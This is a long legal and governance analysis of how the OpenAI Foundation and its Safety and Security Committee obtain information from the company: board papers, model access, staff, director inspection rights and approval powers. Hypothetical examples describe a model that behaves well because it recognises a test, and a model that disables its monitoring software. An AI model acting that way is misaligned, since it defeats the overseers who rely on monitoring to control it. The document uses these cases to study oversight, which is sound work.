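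Such a developer must have an internal process for anonymous reports from employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report if they believe in good faith that the company has broken the transparency rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law counts a single incident as a catastrophe if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The developer must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter.

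Kolter should receive these reports. They are regular, because the law sets the interval, and they nearly always concern safety, so both parts of his right to papers cover them. The company could object that the law requires it to inform "officers and directors", not the board as a body, and that emailing each director separately does not count as sharing information with "the PBC Board". That argument would be weak, and the Delaware wording makes it hard to sustain.

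A larger uncertainty is which legal entity counts as the developer. The law defines a developer as the person that trained the model, and OpenAI has several entities, including OpenAI OpCo, LLC, whose deputy general counsel signed the California memorandum for the Foundation. If a subsidiary trains the models, the law's text requires the reports to go to that subsidiary's officers and directors, and Kolter would receive them only if someone passed them up to the company's board. The law gives the Foundation's directors no right of their own to the reports. The Foundation is an affiliate because it controls the developer, but the law uses affiliates only to add up revenue.

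The law also lets the company withhold a report from any officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing, but the company must still share it with the others. A complaint about the chief executive should therefore reach the rest of the board and, through them, Kolter. But if an employee accused every director, the law would not entitle any of them to the report, and Kolter would receive nothing under paragraph 10. An outside observer would be especially useful in that case.

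Quarterly reports can also arrive too late. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after publishing its early assessment that the model might be critically dangerous. If an employee had complained during those weeks, the company could legally have waited until well after the release to tell its directors. The employee is entitled to monthly updates on the investigation, so they could learn how it was going before the directors learned of the complaint.

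The same law requires companies to report other information to the state, but not to their directors. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Large developers must also send the office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. The office could therefore receive a summary of an unreleased model's risks without Kolter ever seeing it. The Foundation could not get the summary through a public records request, because the law exempts these documents. But the SSC knows that the company must produce the summaries, so the committee can ask for them specifically.

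### How investors' observers compare

Wolf (2019), in *Rights and Obligations of Board Observers*, found little guidance in statutes or court decisions on what observers are entitled to, and concluded that the contract granting the seat defines the role almost entirely. The National Venture Capital Association's model contracts are therefore a useful comparison.

NVCA's *Management Rights Letter* (2020), a template for investors without a board seat, gives the investor's representative copies of all notices, minutes, consents and other material that directors receive, at the same time as the directors. An investor with this letter would normally get the paper on the computing contract on time. An ordinary venture capital fund may therefore have a better right to board papers than the chair of the SSC.

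The letter also lets the board exclude the representative from a document or part of a meeting if it decides in good faith, on legal advice, that this is reasonably necessary to preserve attorney-client privilege, protect highly confidential proprietary information, or for similar reasons. A clause in Law Insider's *Common use of Observer Rights Clause in Contracts*, taken from agreements of companies such as Gossamer Bio, also allows exclusion for conflicts of interest or if the investor is a competitor. The law firm Morrison Foerster connects these exclusions to the fact that observers don't owe the company a director's fiduciary duties. According to Nixon Peabody, another law firm, the association's October 2025 form expanded the exclusions for competitive harm and conflicts of interest.

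Paragraph 10 contains no exclusions, which is its main advantage over an investor's rights. A company could reasonably call unreleased research, model weights and security flaws highly confidential, and these are also what the SSC most needs to hear about. Under paragraph 25, the memorandum contains all the terms the parties agreed, which strengthens Kolter's position by making it harder to argue for an unwritten exception.

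The company might still ask Kolter to leave while its lawyers advised the board on a dispute with the Foundation, since an outsider's presence can destroy attorney-client privilege. The law firm Stradley Ronon recommends that companies expressly reserve this power, but the memorandum does not. However, the company is not a party to the memorandum in its own right, and it may have a separate observer agreement with Kolter or the Foundation that contains the usual exclusions. If so, the agreement should at least require the company to tell him when it withholds something, as one clause collected by Law Insider does, because he might not notice otherwise.

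A stock market listing would make paragraph 10 more unusual. The association's model letter ends when the company goes public, which Nixon Peabody describes as typical of investors' contractual rights. Paragraph 10 has no end date, and the memorandum ends only if both parties agree in writing. After a listing, Kolter would be one of very few outsiders who regularly saw a public company's inside information. Wolf warned that a company's conflict-of-interest and share-trading rules may not apply to observers unless their agreement includes them, so OpenAI would have good reason to add such terms if it has not already.

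### Observers and directors in court

The leading decision on observers is *Obasi v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals*, from the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit. Tibet Pharmaceuticals sold shares to the public without disclosing that the operating business behind it had defaulted on a loan. The Chinese government then froze that business's assets, and the company did not disclose that either. When the share price collapsed, investors sued under Section 11 of the Securities Act, which makes directors, and people named as "performing similar functions", liable for false or incomplete statements in a company's registration documents. The defendants included two nonvoting board observers, Hayden Zou and L. McCarthy Downs.

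In *Obasi Investment Ltd v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (2019), Judge Hardiman concluded for the majority that the observers' functions were not similar enough to those of directors. The observers could not vote, they were loyal to the investment bank that had chosen them and not to Tibet's shareholders, and those shareholders could not vote them out. Judge Cowen dissented, arguing that the majority had read "similar" too narrowly. The company had conceded in its documents that the observers might "significantly influence" the board.

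The law firm Proskauer thought the court had suggested its analysis might apply to observers more broadly, while Wolf said the decision was limited to the Section 11 question. Wolf's reading fits the opinion better, because Hardiman described that question as the only one before the court. The decision does not establish what an observer is entitled to know.

Kolter resembles the two observers in most ways. He cannot vote on the company's board, he owes his duties to the Foundation, and the company's ordinary shareholders cannot remove him. But Zou and Downs could only try to persuade directors, whereas Kolter chairs a committee that can stop the company from releasing its main product. Hardiman based the test on formal power and noted that the title of observer would not protect someone whose formal power resembled a director's. If OpenAI lists its shares and an undisclosed safety problem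 later causes losses, investors may have a somewhat better case against Kolter than Tibet's investors had against Zou and Downs. The case would still be difficult, because the power to halt releases is much less than the power to run the company. But even a small risk of personal liability would give him another reason to insist on complete board papers.

Removal also works differently for Kolter. A board can normally replace the chair of its own committee, and the memorandum names Kolter as chair only at the time of the recapitalization. The Foundation directors who also sit on the company's board could probably end his guaranteed access by choosing a new chair who is not on the company's board.

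Antitrust officials have treated observers more like directors. In January 2025, the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI of illegally sharing board members with Microsoft. The agencies said that observers are not exempt from the law on shared directors, and that former directors could still have sensitive competitive information, according to The Star's *US supports Musk argument in OpenAI lawsuit* (2025). The case involved Dee Templeton, a Microsoft executive who held a nonvoting seat on OpenAI's board from November 2023 until July 2024, according to Gizmodo. The brief is not a court ruling, but it is a useful corrective to *Obasi*, because an observer may have very little power and still learn almost everything the directors know.

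### Passing papers to the rest of the Foundation

Paragraph 10 gives the papers to the chair, and the memorandum does not address whether the chair may pass them to the SSC or the rest of the Foundation's board. This makes little difference to most of the Foundation's directors, because they also sit on the company's board and receive the same papers there. It matters more when the SSC wants to use a paper, for example by discussing it at a meeting, quoting it in the minutes or asking an outside expert to check it.

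The purpose of the right supports sharing the papers, at least within the SSC. Kolter receives them because he chairs the committee, and it would make little sense for him to vote on a release using information that he had to hide from the other members. The company could reply that contracts which allow sharing often do so expressly. The memorandum has no clause like one collected by Law Insider, which requires the observer to keep information confidential but allows disclosure to the investor that appointed the observer, for use in managing its investment.

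The memorandum has no confidentiality clause either, and Wolf noted that an observer may have no duty of confidentiality unless the agreement includes one. On its own, the memorandum therefore leaves Kolter fairly free to share papers within the Foundation. But OpenAI is very unlikely to give anyone its board papers without a confidentiality agreement, and that agreement probably determines who else may read them. Stradley Ronon advises companies to extend the restrictions to everyone with whom the observer may share information. If OpenAI did this, the SSC's experts could see the papers after accepting the same restrictions, though a stricter agreement might keep the papers from them entirely.

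### The second Foundation-only director

Paragraph 14 required at least one "current NFP director" besides the SSC's chair to be serving only on the Foundation's board by 28 October 2026, a year after the recapitalization. Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the SSC on 9 September 2026. The Foundation announced that he would also be a nonvoting observer on the company's board.

Whether this satisfied paragraph 14 depends on the word "current". If it means a director at the time of the memorandum, Christiano does not qualify, and one of the existing directors should have left the company's board. OpenAI's earlier statement that a second director would "transition" to the Foundation's board fits that reading. If "current" means a director at the deadline, he qualifies. He clearly satisfies the Delaware commitment, which, as the state's Department of Justice summarized it, requires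 only that two Foundation directors, including the SSC's chair, not serve on the company's board. Under the stricter reading, the observer would have been a former company director who already knew the business from the inside. An observer who has never been a director of the company, like Christiano, arguably serves the paragraph's purpose better.

He is also likely to take a broad view of which papers concern safety. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but stressed that these estimates were subjective. He did not think that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. One of his main worries is that automated research could make AI improve very quickly. A contract that greatly increased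 the company's computing power would be directly relevant to that worry, even if management classified it as a financial matter.

Christiano's right to see such a contract is weaker than Kolter's. Paragraph 10 gives observer rights only to the chair, and paragraph 14 keeps the second director off the company's board without giving him anything in return. His observer seat rests on two OpenAI statements, the Foundation's announcement and an earlier promise on OpenAI's web page about its structure. Neither specifies which papers he receives or whether he may attend committee meetings. OpenAI could withdraw the seat without breaking any published term of the memorandum. He would still be on the SSC and could use the committee's own requests for information, and if he ever became its chair, he would gain the paragraph 10 rights automatically.

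The recusal Christiano promised applies to his work as a federal adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It does not limit what he can read or decide at the Foundation, and OpenAI has announced no matching recusal.

Some restriction might be reasonable, since the company's board papers could discuss its negotiating position on a federal contract or on government testing of its models. The concern has probably grown since his appointment. The center now appears to be called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that its staff were informally reporting to a White House office. No published term would stop the company from withholding papers about its federal dealings from Christiano for that reason, though Kolter could still attend the meeting where the board discussed them.

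## Access to models, research and staff

If Kolter doubts a claim in a board paper, checking it usually requires using the model the paper describes, examining the data behind the conclusions, and finding people with the skill and time to do both. Paragraph 13 of the California memorandum comes closest to giving the Foundation these things, by committing the company to supply staff and resources under the Support and Services Agreement.

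California may not have the final text of this agreement, because paragraph 13, unlike paragraph 9, does not require OpenAI to send the state the contract. Paragraph 13 describes what the agreement must contain, but the unpublished text may add definitions or procedures that make access easier or harder.

### What the company must provide

Paragraph 13 of the California Attorney General's memorandum covers only resources that the Foundation "reasonably" requires to support its mission. Both organizations must also act reasonably and with the intent of advancing that mission. The intent requirement helps the Foundation, because the company would breach it by refusing a request only to protect its profits.

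The Foundation can ask for advanced research, intellectual property, products and platforms, operational and programmatic support, and the company's employees. Products and platforms include AI models and APIs, which let other software use a model. The list follows the words "including but not limited to", so other resources can also qualify. The company must provide all of this for free, so it cannot discourage a request by quoting a high price for computing time.

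To protect commercial interests, arrangements for access to advanced research and intellectual property must preserve the value of that property, whether it belongs to the company or the Foundation. This condition concerns how access works. The company could require the Foundation's staff to read a sensitive research paper on a secure computer, but it would struggle to justify withholding the paper if a secure computer would protect it.

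If the two organizations cannot agree, the Foundation's board decides which services and resources the mission reasonably requires. This is the most valuable term in paragraph 13, and neither the chair's right to board papers nor the SSC's implied right to test results has an equivalent. The company also cannot end the agreement, and paragraph 13 with it, without the Foundation's written consent.

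The paragraph sets no deadline for answering a request and does not specify who may make one on the Foundation's behalf. It also does not require the company to provide information without a request.

The Delaware commitment is shorter. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's summary, the Foundation "will have access" to almost the same list of resources, with the intent of advancing the mission. The summary describes broader access than the California text because it includes no test of reasonable need and no protection for intellectual property. But it also lacks the ban on charging, the rule for settling disputes and the limit on termination, so on its own it would leave the Foundation with a broad right and no clear way to win a dispute over it.

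Some of these differences may come from the summarizing. Not For Private Gain cites both states' documents for the duty to provide staff and resources at no cost. Since one contract has to satisfy both states, California's more detailed terms are probably the better guide to its contents.

### Grantmaking or oversight

The memorandum does not settle whether the Foundation can use paragraph 13 to check on the company, or only to run its charitable programs.

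The wording of paragraph 13 suggests help with the Foundation's programs more than supervision of the company. The paragraph refers to support, services and resources, but not to audits, inspections, records or reports. "Programmatic support" is the kind of phrase a charity uses for help with its projects. Where the memorandum deals with supervising the company, it uses terms that do not appear in paragraph 13. Paragraph 2 preserves the Foundation's "control and oversight", paragraph 9 has the SSC "overseeing and reviewing" safety practices, and paragraph 10 entitles the committee's chair to "information".

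The history of the negotiations also suggests that access was meant for programs. In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the new structure would give the nonprofit technological and financial resources to "support programs that scale the benefits of AI". Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had three aims in her review, according to her department. One was to keep the nonprofit in control of the company. She included access to technology in a separate aim, fair treatment of the nonprofit in the transaction, "both financially and in terms of access to OpenAI's technology". On that account, access to models was part of what the nonprofit received in the deal, much like its shares.

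The best argument that paragraph 13 covers oversight rests on the word "Mission". The paragraph covers whatever the Foundation reasonably needs to support its mission, which is very broad. The Foundation can pursue that mission by making grants and, arguably more directly, by preventing the company from releasing a dangerous model. Paragraph 5 requires the Foundation's directors to act to further the mission, and they do so when they supervise the company as well as when they approve a grant. The drafters could have excluded supervision by limiting paragraph 13 to the Foundation's charitable programs, but they left the list open and put "operational" support next to "programmatic" support.

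Outside readers have tended to assume that the clause helps with oversight. On the day OpenAI completed the recapitalization, the newsletter Obsolete counted it among the deal's governance protections and described it as a right to "access certain information" from the company. Paragraph 13 does not contain the word "information", so this paraphrase was broader than the text. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the paragraph, in part because the group could find no staff supporting the SSC. That criticism is valid only if oversight is one of the purposes for which the company must provide people.

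The oversight reading fits the text better, though the drafters probably had programs mainly in mind. Nothing in paragraph 13 excludes oversight, and it would be odd if the Foundation could borrow an engineer to help a charity with its software but not to help the SSC understand a dangerous model. The clause plainly covers oversight requests for the use of a model or an employee's time, but whether it covers requests for documents is debatable.

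The two purposes also overlap. *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, a March 2026 note by Bret Taylor, the chair of both boards, includes independent testing of AI models among the things the Foundation intends to fund. If a grant recipient needed an unreleased OpenAI model for such tests, the Foundation could ask for it even on the narrow reading and then pass the test results to the SSC.

### An example: checking a safety finding

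Suppose the company tells the SSC that an unreleased model almost never tries to disable the software that monitors it. The committee is not convinced, because the model may have recognized that it was in a test and behaved well for that reason. The Foundation therefore asks for use of the model, the raw logs of the original evaluation, and two company researchers for a month to repeat the evaluation. The table applies the conditions of paragraph 13 to this request.

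| Condition | The company's likely objection | The Foundation's likely answer | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request supports the mission | The paragraph is for charitable programs | Preventing harm from AI is part of the mission | The Foundation's board, unless the company disputes what the paragraph means |
| The Foundation reasonably requires the resources | The SSC has had a briefing, and a sample of the logs would be enough | A briefing cannot reveal its own mistakes, and a sample could miss rare behavior | The Foundation's board |
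| The paragraph covers the resources | An unreleased model is not a product, and the list does not mention logs | The list names AI models and employees, and it is open-ended | The Foundation's board, with the same reservation |
| Access preserves the value of intellectual property | Copies of the model or logs could leak | The work can take place on the company's own systems | Unclear, because the rule on disputes does not mention access arrangements |
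| The company provides the resources free | Two researchers for a month is too much for one check | The company must bear the cost of any reasonable request | The Foundation's board |

Access to the researchers should be the easiest to obtain, since paragraph 13 explicitly covers employees. Access to the model is only slightly harder. If the company argued that an unreleased model was not yet a product, the Foundation could reply that it must then be advanced research, which the paragraph also covers.

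The logs are harder to obtain because they are records, and a company determined to resist could say that it had promised services, not disclosure. The Foundation might get around this by asking the company for researchers who already have access to the logs and having them do the analysis, although the Foundation's own experts could not check their work.

Testing the model on the company's systems would be a sensible compromise, and for a model with dangerous abilities it would also be safer than making a copy. But the company would control the test environment, so the Foundation would need to confirm that the logs were complete and that it was testing the same version of the model as in the original evaluation, with the same instructions and safeguards. It would also need to keep its tests private from the company's engineers, who could adjust the model to pass if they read the tests in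 advance.

The mission-only rule in paragraph 8 would make it hard for the company to object that a month of checking would delay a profitable release. The company could still argue that the researchers needed for the checking were doing more important safety work elsewhere. The Foundation should take that objection seriously, because leaving them there might serve the mission better.

If the two sides still disagreed, paragraph 13 would give the decision to the Foundation's board rather than the SSC. Most of the board's members are also directors of the company. The board could decide that the check required two researchers and all the logs, and the company would have to supply them. The company's only remaining argument against the decision would be that the board had acted unreasonably, since both organizations must act reasonably. The company could also accept the decision and then argue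 about confidentiality terms, which might take longer than the check.

The lack of a deadline is a serious weakness when a release is close. If the company planned to launch the model in two weeks, a month-long check under paragraph 13 would finish too late unless the SSC used its power to hold the release. Paragraph 13 could be especially useful during training or after an incident, because the Foundation can make a request even when there is no release to approve.

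Borrowed researchers would return to the company after a month, and managers responsible for the original finding might influence their pay and promotion. The Foundation could ask for people from another team, but paragraph 13 does not establish who chooses them. Experts employed by the Foundation would be more independent, and they could use the paragraph to obtain the model and data and draw their own conclusions.

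### People to use the access

Someone at the Foundation has to design such a check, supervise it and notice when logs are missing. The SSC's members are part-time directors who could do little of this themselves, and the Foundation appears to have hired nobody to do it for them.

Taylor announced the first full-time hires on 24 March 2026:

| Person | Role at the Foundation | Background |
|---|---|---|
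| Jacob Trefethen | Head of Life Sciences and Curing Diseases | Oversaw more than $500 million in grants at Coefficient Giving |
| Wojciech Zaremba | Head of AI Resilience | Co-founder of OpenAI |
| Anna Makanju | Head of AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy | Former OpenAI vice president |
| Robert Kaiden | Chief Financial Officer | Senior roles at Deloitte and Twitter |
| Jeff Arnold | Director of Operations | Early member of OpenAI |

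Taylor did not give any of the five responsibility for overseeing the company. Three of them had worked at OpenAI, which should help them know whom to ask for information but also makes them less independent than outsiders would be. Zaremba is probably the best placed to help the SSC because he knows OpenAI's research from the inside, but his job is to fund work on children's safety, biosecurity and model safety.

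Recruitment over the summer was similar. On 20 August the OpenAI Foundation called its team "still small" and said it was hiring for more than 20 roles. It highlighted those in Alzheimer's research, grant operations, recruitment and program management. It also advertised for accountants, a grants officer and a head of communications. The *Program Officer, AI Model Safety* job belongs to the AI Resilience grant program, though its title might suggest an oversight post.

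The Foundation also had no chief executive. Taylor's March note announced a search for an executive director, and Inside Philanthropy (2026) called the role "the most important hire OpenAI hasn't made". In September, Not For Private Gain reported that the post was still empty. The vacancy affects paragraph 13 because an executive would normally make requests to the company, pursue late answers and take a refusal to the board. Without one, directors have to do this themselves or find an employee to do it alongside another job.

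The Foundation could afford an oversight team. It planned to spend at least $1 billion in the year after March 2026, and ten specialists at $1 million each would cost 1% of that. Experienced AI researchers are hard to recruit, and a new organization cannot fill every post at once, but a year after the recapitalization the Foundation had not publicly advertised for an oversight team.

### Taylor's account of the nonprofit

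Taylor's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026 may help explain why. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he indicated that it did not. According to the trial transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, he described the company as "the part of OpenAI that does AI research and ensures safety" and the nonprofit as "not a research organization" but a "grantmaking organization".

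Taylor's answer to the question about research was reasonable. Not For Private Gain accepts that the nonprofit's job is not to carry out safety research. An overseer does not have to do the work it oversees, just as a company's audit committee does not keep the accounts. But Taylor also said that ensuring safety was the company's job, and he described the nonprofit without mentioning its power to stop a release. His March note also leaves out oversight of the company. It gives the Foundation two purposes, using AI to solve hard problems and preparing society for the challenges AI brings.

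This matters for paragraph 13 because Taylor chairs the board that decides what the Foundation reasonably requires. A board that thinks of the Foundation as a grantmaker might readily approve a request for engineers to support an Alzheimer's project, but see less reason to borrow researchers to check the company's safety tests. The paragraph's strongest term is useful for oversight only if the directors want to use it for oversight.

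OpenAI's public statements suggest that it expects the SSC to rely on the company's experts. When OpenAI formed the committee in 2024, its members included five of the company's technical and policy specialists, among them the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the head of preparedness, Aleksander Madry. OpenAI also promised to consult outside safety and security experts. By September 2024, the committee consisted of outside directors, who depended on the regular contact with company teams that OpenAI had promised. The change made the committee more independent of management but removed the members who best understood the tests.

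This arrangement is defensible because company researchers know the models better than any outsider could, and a small committee can ask them questions without building a second safety department. The SSC's requests for more data have delayed releases, even though it has no known staff of its own. But regular contact with the company's teams helps only as far as those teams are able and willing to identify their own mistakes.

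The clearest change since Not For Private Gain's September report is Paul Christiano's appointment. In the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, Taylor predicted that Christiano would "strengthen the Board's oversight". Taylor had described a less active role for the nonprofit at trial. Christiano hoped to provide "expertise and assistance" to the SSC. He could probably design the check in the example above, and would know which logs to ask for. But his appointment does not give the committee full-time staff.

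Otherwise, the Foundation's announcements were still about its charitable work. In early October it presented three priority programs on its website, in life sciences, AI resilience and civil society. Later that autumn it added news about helping cities and funding community groups. It had not announced an executive director or any oversight staff.

The SSC may have more help than the public knows about, because under paragraph 13 the company could assign employees to the committee without announcing it, and the Foundation could hire consultants privately. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose the funding, personnel and technology it had provided to the SSC, with figures that outsiders could track over time, and to say whether the incidents of 2026 had led it to provide more. Even a count of the people working for the committee would help show whether the Foundation is using paragraph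 13 for oversight at all.

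## Shared directors and approval powers as sources of information

The Foundation can learn much about the company without borrowing the company's staff or models, because nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. These nine read the company's board papers and question its managers. Unlike the SSC's chair, they also have a legal right to inspect its records. The Foundation benefits from this only if they use what they know when they act as Foundation directors.

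### Who sits on both boards

At the recapitalization, the Foundation had nine directors, and all except Zico Kolter were also company directors. One of the nine, Larry Summers, has since left. In July 2026, the Foundation announced that David Vélez and Robin Vince were joining both boards. Paul Christiano joined only the Foundation's board in September.

| Foundation director | Role on the company's board | On the SSC? | Commercial ties to OpenAI or its market |
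|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor | Chair | No | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Sam Altman | Director and chief executive | No | Has invested in OpenAI partners and suppliers, including Helion Energy |
| Adam D'Angelo | Director | Yes | Runs Quora, whose Poe platform is a major OpenAI customer |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Director | No | None listed |
| Paul Nakasone | Director | Yes | None listed |
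| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Director | No | His firm is a partner in a $30 billion AI data center fund |
| Nicole Seligman | Director | Yes | None listed |
| David Vélez | Director | No | Runs Nubank, an OpenAI customer |
| Robin Vince | Director | No | Runs BNY, an OpenAI customer |
| Zico Kolter | Observer | Yes (chair) | None listed |
| Paul Christiano | Observer | Yes | Joined after the list was made |

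The ties come from a list that Not For Private Gain published in September 2026. The SSC column assumes that the four members OpenAI named in 2024 are still on the committee. Inside Philanthropy reported that one of them, Nakasone, still is.

Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. They appear to be the company's only directors, since OpenAI has not named any from outside the Foundation. They also hold three of the five seats on the Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

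### A director's right to inspect records

Section 220(d) of Delaware's corporation law lets any director examine the company's books and records "for a purpose reasonably related to the director's position as a director". If the company refuses, the director can sue in the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, where the company must prove the purpose improper. Delaware judges have called a director's right to information "essentially unfettered". They reason that directors are responsible for the company and cannot do their job if managers or fellow directors choose what they see.

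This right covers much more than the board papers that Kolter receives. A dual director who doubted a summary of a model's safety tests could demand the full results, the incident logs or engineers' emails about a failure, even if management had never shown them to the board.

A safety inquiry should easily meet the purpose test, because the mission-only rule makes investigating a dangerous model part of a company director's job. A dual director who wanted records only to help the Foundation plan its grants would have a weaker claim.

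Directors lose the right to inspect records under Section 220(d) when they leave the board. The right does not include the use of a model or an engineer's time, which paragraph 13 of the California memorandum provides. Section 220(d) does not mention the records of subsidiaries, and OpenAI has several. Although the court treats inspection lawsuits as urgent, they usually take months, which is too slow for a release like Astra's. Directors rarely sue their own companies, so the right is useful mainly because the company's lawyers know they would probably lose such a lawsuit.

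Within the SSC, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman have this right because they are company directors. Kolter and Christiano, who know the most about AI, do not. They could still see the records if the committee had one of the three directors demand them and that director was allowed to share them.

### When directors may share what they know

Directors normally have to keep a company's information confidential. Delaware courts make an exception for some shareholders with their own representative on the board. Four Court of Chancery decisions show the scope of that exception.

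*Kortum v. Webasto Sunroofs* (2000) concerned a sunroof maker half owned by the German company Webasto. Webasto and one of its board representatives asked to see the sunroof maker's records. The court allowed the inspection despite concern that Webasto might use the records to compete. Later courts have cited *Kortum* for the rule that a shareholder is generally entitled to the same information as a director who is understood to represent it.

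*Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013) extended this reasoning to legal advice. Jason Kalisman was a director of Morgans Hotel Group and a founder of its largest shareholder. Other directors kept him from seeing advice that the company's lawyers had given about a restructuring. The court ordered Morgans to produce it, because a company's directors are joint clients of its lawyers. It recognized three ways to limit a director's access:

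- The parties can agree on limits in advance.
- The board can openly form a special committee, which may hire its own lawyers and keep their advice from other directors.
- Once a director and the company are clearly adversaries, the director can no longer expect to see the company's legal advice on their dispute.

In *Hyde Park v. FairXchange* (2023), a venture capital fund that had a partner on a company's board challenged the company's sale price. The fund wanted the legal advice that the board had received while the partner was a director. The company had used none of the three limits during that time, so it could not withhold the advice from the director or the fund. The court said that a shareholder can presumptively see what a director sees if the shareholder put the director on the board through a contract or its own voting power, or if the director also controls the shareholder or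 owes it fiduciary duties.

*Icahn Partners v. deSouza* (2024) shows a limit of the exception. The investor Carl Icahn nominated one of his employees, Andrew Teno, to the board of the gene-sequencing company Illumina. Teno was elected by a vote of all shareholders, and Icahn's stake was too small to elect him on its own. Teno then shared privileged information with Icahn's firms, which used it in a lawsuit against Illumina's directors. The court struck the information from the complaint because Icahn had no contractual right to the seat and Teno did not have a controlling or fiduciary role in Icahn's firms.

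The Foundation is in a much better position than Icahn. It appoints every company director through its Class N stock, and the nine dual directors also owe it fiduciary duties, so it fits both situations in *Hyde Park*. OpenAI could object that most of these directors sit on the company's board as independent individuals and do not represent the Foundation. That might weaken an argument based on *Kortum*, but the Foundation still chose them, and they still serve on its board.

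*Weinberger v. UOP* (1983) shows what kind of sharing can breach a director's duties. Signal owned just over half of UOP and wanted to buy the rest. Two people who sat on both boards used UOP's information to prepare a study showing that Signal could profitably pay more than it later offered, but did not show it to UOP's outside directors. The Delaware Supreme Court held that they had breached their duties to UOP, and that serving on two boards does not reduce a director's duty to either company. A dual director at OpenAI who secretly helped the Foundation get a better price in a deal with the company would risk the same result. Telling the SSC about a dangerous model is very different, because on safety the company's directors must put the mission first, just as the Foundation's must.

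### A safety problem in a company meeting

In a hypothetical case, managers tell a company board meeting that a model in training has switched off some of its monitoring software. The company's lawyers advise on whether the company must tell regulators, and management recommends continuing the training run. A director who also sits on the Foundation's board thinks the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) should know.

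The director can almost certainly tell Kolter what the managers reported. The director could also obtain the logs under section 220(d) and bring them to the SSC. The Foundation could also see the lawyers' advice, on the reasoning in *Hyde Park*. The SSC should be more careful about passing that advice to outside experts, because disclosing it beyond the company and the Foundation could destroy the privilege.

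These cases allow a director to share information but do not ensure that the director will. The best argument that the director must do so is paragraph 5 of the California Attorney General's memorandum, which requires Foundation directors to further the mission and to act with loyalty and care. A Foundation director who knew that a model had disabled its monitoring would find it hard to defend letting the SSC approve the model without mentioning this, though the SSC might never find out.

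The company could use any of the three limits from *Kalisman*. An advance agreement is the hardest for outsiders to assess, because the SSC approval contract, the Support and Services Agreement or a confidentiality policy for directors might already restrict information sharing. The Corporate Governance Guidelines might also do so, although the company cannot change them without the Foundation's approval.

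If the SSC demanded an expensive safeguard, the company's board would find it awkward to set up a special committee, with separate lawyers, to negotiate at arm's length. Every known company director is also a Foundation director and so owes duties to the Foundation. The company would need a director from outside the Foundation's board, and only the Foundation can appoint one. Even then, Kolter could argue that paragraph 10 lets him attend the committee's meetings, since it contains no exclusions.

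An open dispute would have a more immediate effect. If the SSC halted a release and the company hired lawyers to contest the decision, dual directors who sided with the SSC could lose access to the company's legal advice about the dispute. They would keep access to the underlying facts, such as test results and logs, because discussing these with a lawyer does not make them privileged.

### What the approvals reveal

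The Foundation also learns about the company when the company needs its approval. Each of the six approvals that paragraph 7 of the memorandum requires should give the Foundation some information, though the paragraph does not entitle it to any particular document.

| The company needs approval to | What the Foundation should learn | What it may not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Sell itself or its material assets | The buyer, price and terms, before the company signs | Earlier talks, and purchases of any size |
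| Create most kinds of stock that can vote on directors | Who would gain votes, and why | Class B shares issued for an acquisition, which are exempt |
| Issue more Class N stock | Who would share the Foundation's special powers | The company's other fundraising plans |
| Amend the article stating its mission | The new wording and the reasons for it | How the company applies the existing wording |
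| Amend its Corporate Governance Guidelines | The proposed rules for the board | Whether directors follow the current rules |
| Amend its certificate or bylaws in a way that singles out the Class N holder for harm | The proposed change | Amendments that the company considers harmless to that holder |

In the last row, the company is the first to judge whether an amendment does that kind of harm. For example, a new bylaw that made it harder to dismiss the chief executive would reduce the Foundation's influence in practice, but the company could say that the bylaw affected all shareholders equally.

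Under paragraphs 19 and 20, the Foundation must give the California attorney general at least 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a material cut in Class N rights. The notice must include all material facts. The Foundation has to get those facts from the company first, so it has a good reason to insist on full answers.

None of the six approvals covers training, testing or releasing a model. They could help the Foundation notice a change in who controls the company, but it would not have learned about the Hugging Face break-in from them. Dual directors would already know about most of these proposals from discussing them as company directors. The approvals mainly inform Kolter and Christiano and create a written record of what the company asked for.

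That record could soon be useful, because a stock market listing might require new voting shares or changes to the certificate. Not For Private Gain found no sign that the company had taken any of the six steps without approval. It asked the Foundation to publish any approval the Foundation gives for a listing.

### Appointment and removal as leverage

OpenAI says the Foundation can replace the company's directors "at any time". If managers ignored a request for information from the SSC, the Foundation could ask the company's board to order them to respond, and could replace directors who refused.

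The votes needed make this more practical than it may seem. Dismissing the chief executive takes two-thirds of the nonemployee directors, or six of what appear to be eight. Replacing company directors would also take six votes if the Foundation's board acts by a simple majority of its eleven members, but Kolter and Christiano could cast two of those. Four dual directors could then join them to change the company's board, even though four votes are too few to dismiss the chief executive directly.

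The Foundation could also use its power of appointment in a friendlier way, by appointing an AI safety expert from outside its own board to the company's board. That person would have full inspection rights under section 220(d) and, because the Foundation had chosen them, could probably share the results with the SSC. This would add expertise and a new source of information without creating another dual director.

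The Delaware Department of Justice describes the Foundation's power to appoint directors as "sole", but does not use that word for its power to remove them, because other shareholders can also remove directors through a two-thirds shareholder vote. According to Not For Private Gain's November 2025 statement, these shareholders can remove no more than a third of the board this way in any twelve months, or three people on a board of nine.

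The Foundation can probably protect a director whom it supports. If its stake is about 22.3% and each share has one vote, the other shareholders hold 77.7%, and they would need this fraction of their shares to reach two-thirds of the total:

66.7% ÷ 77.7% ≈ 86%

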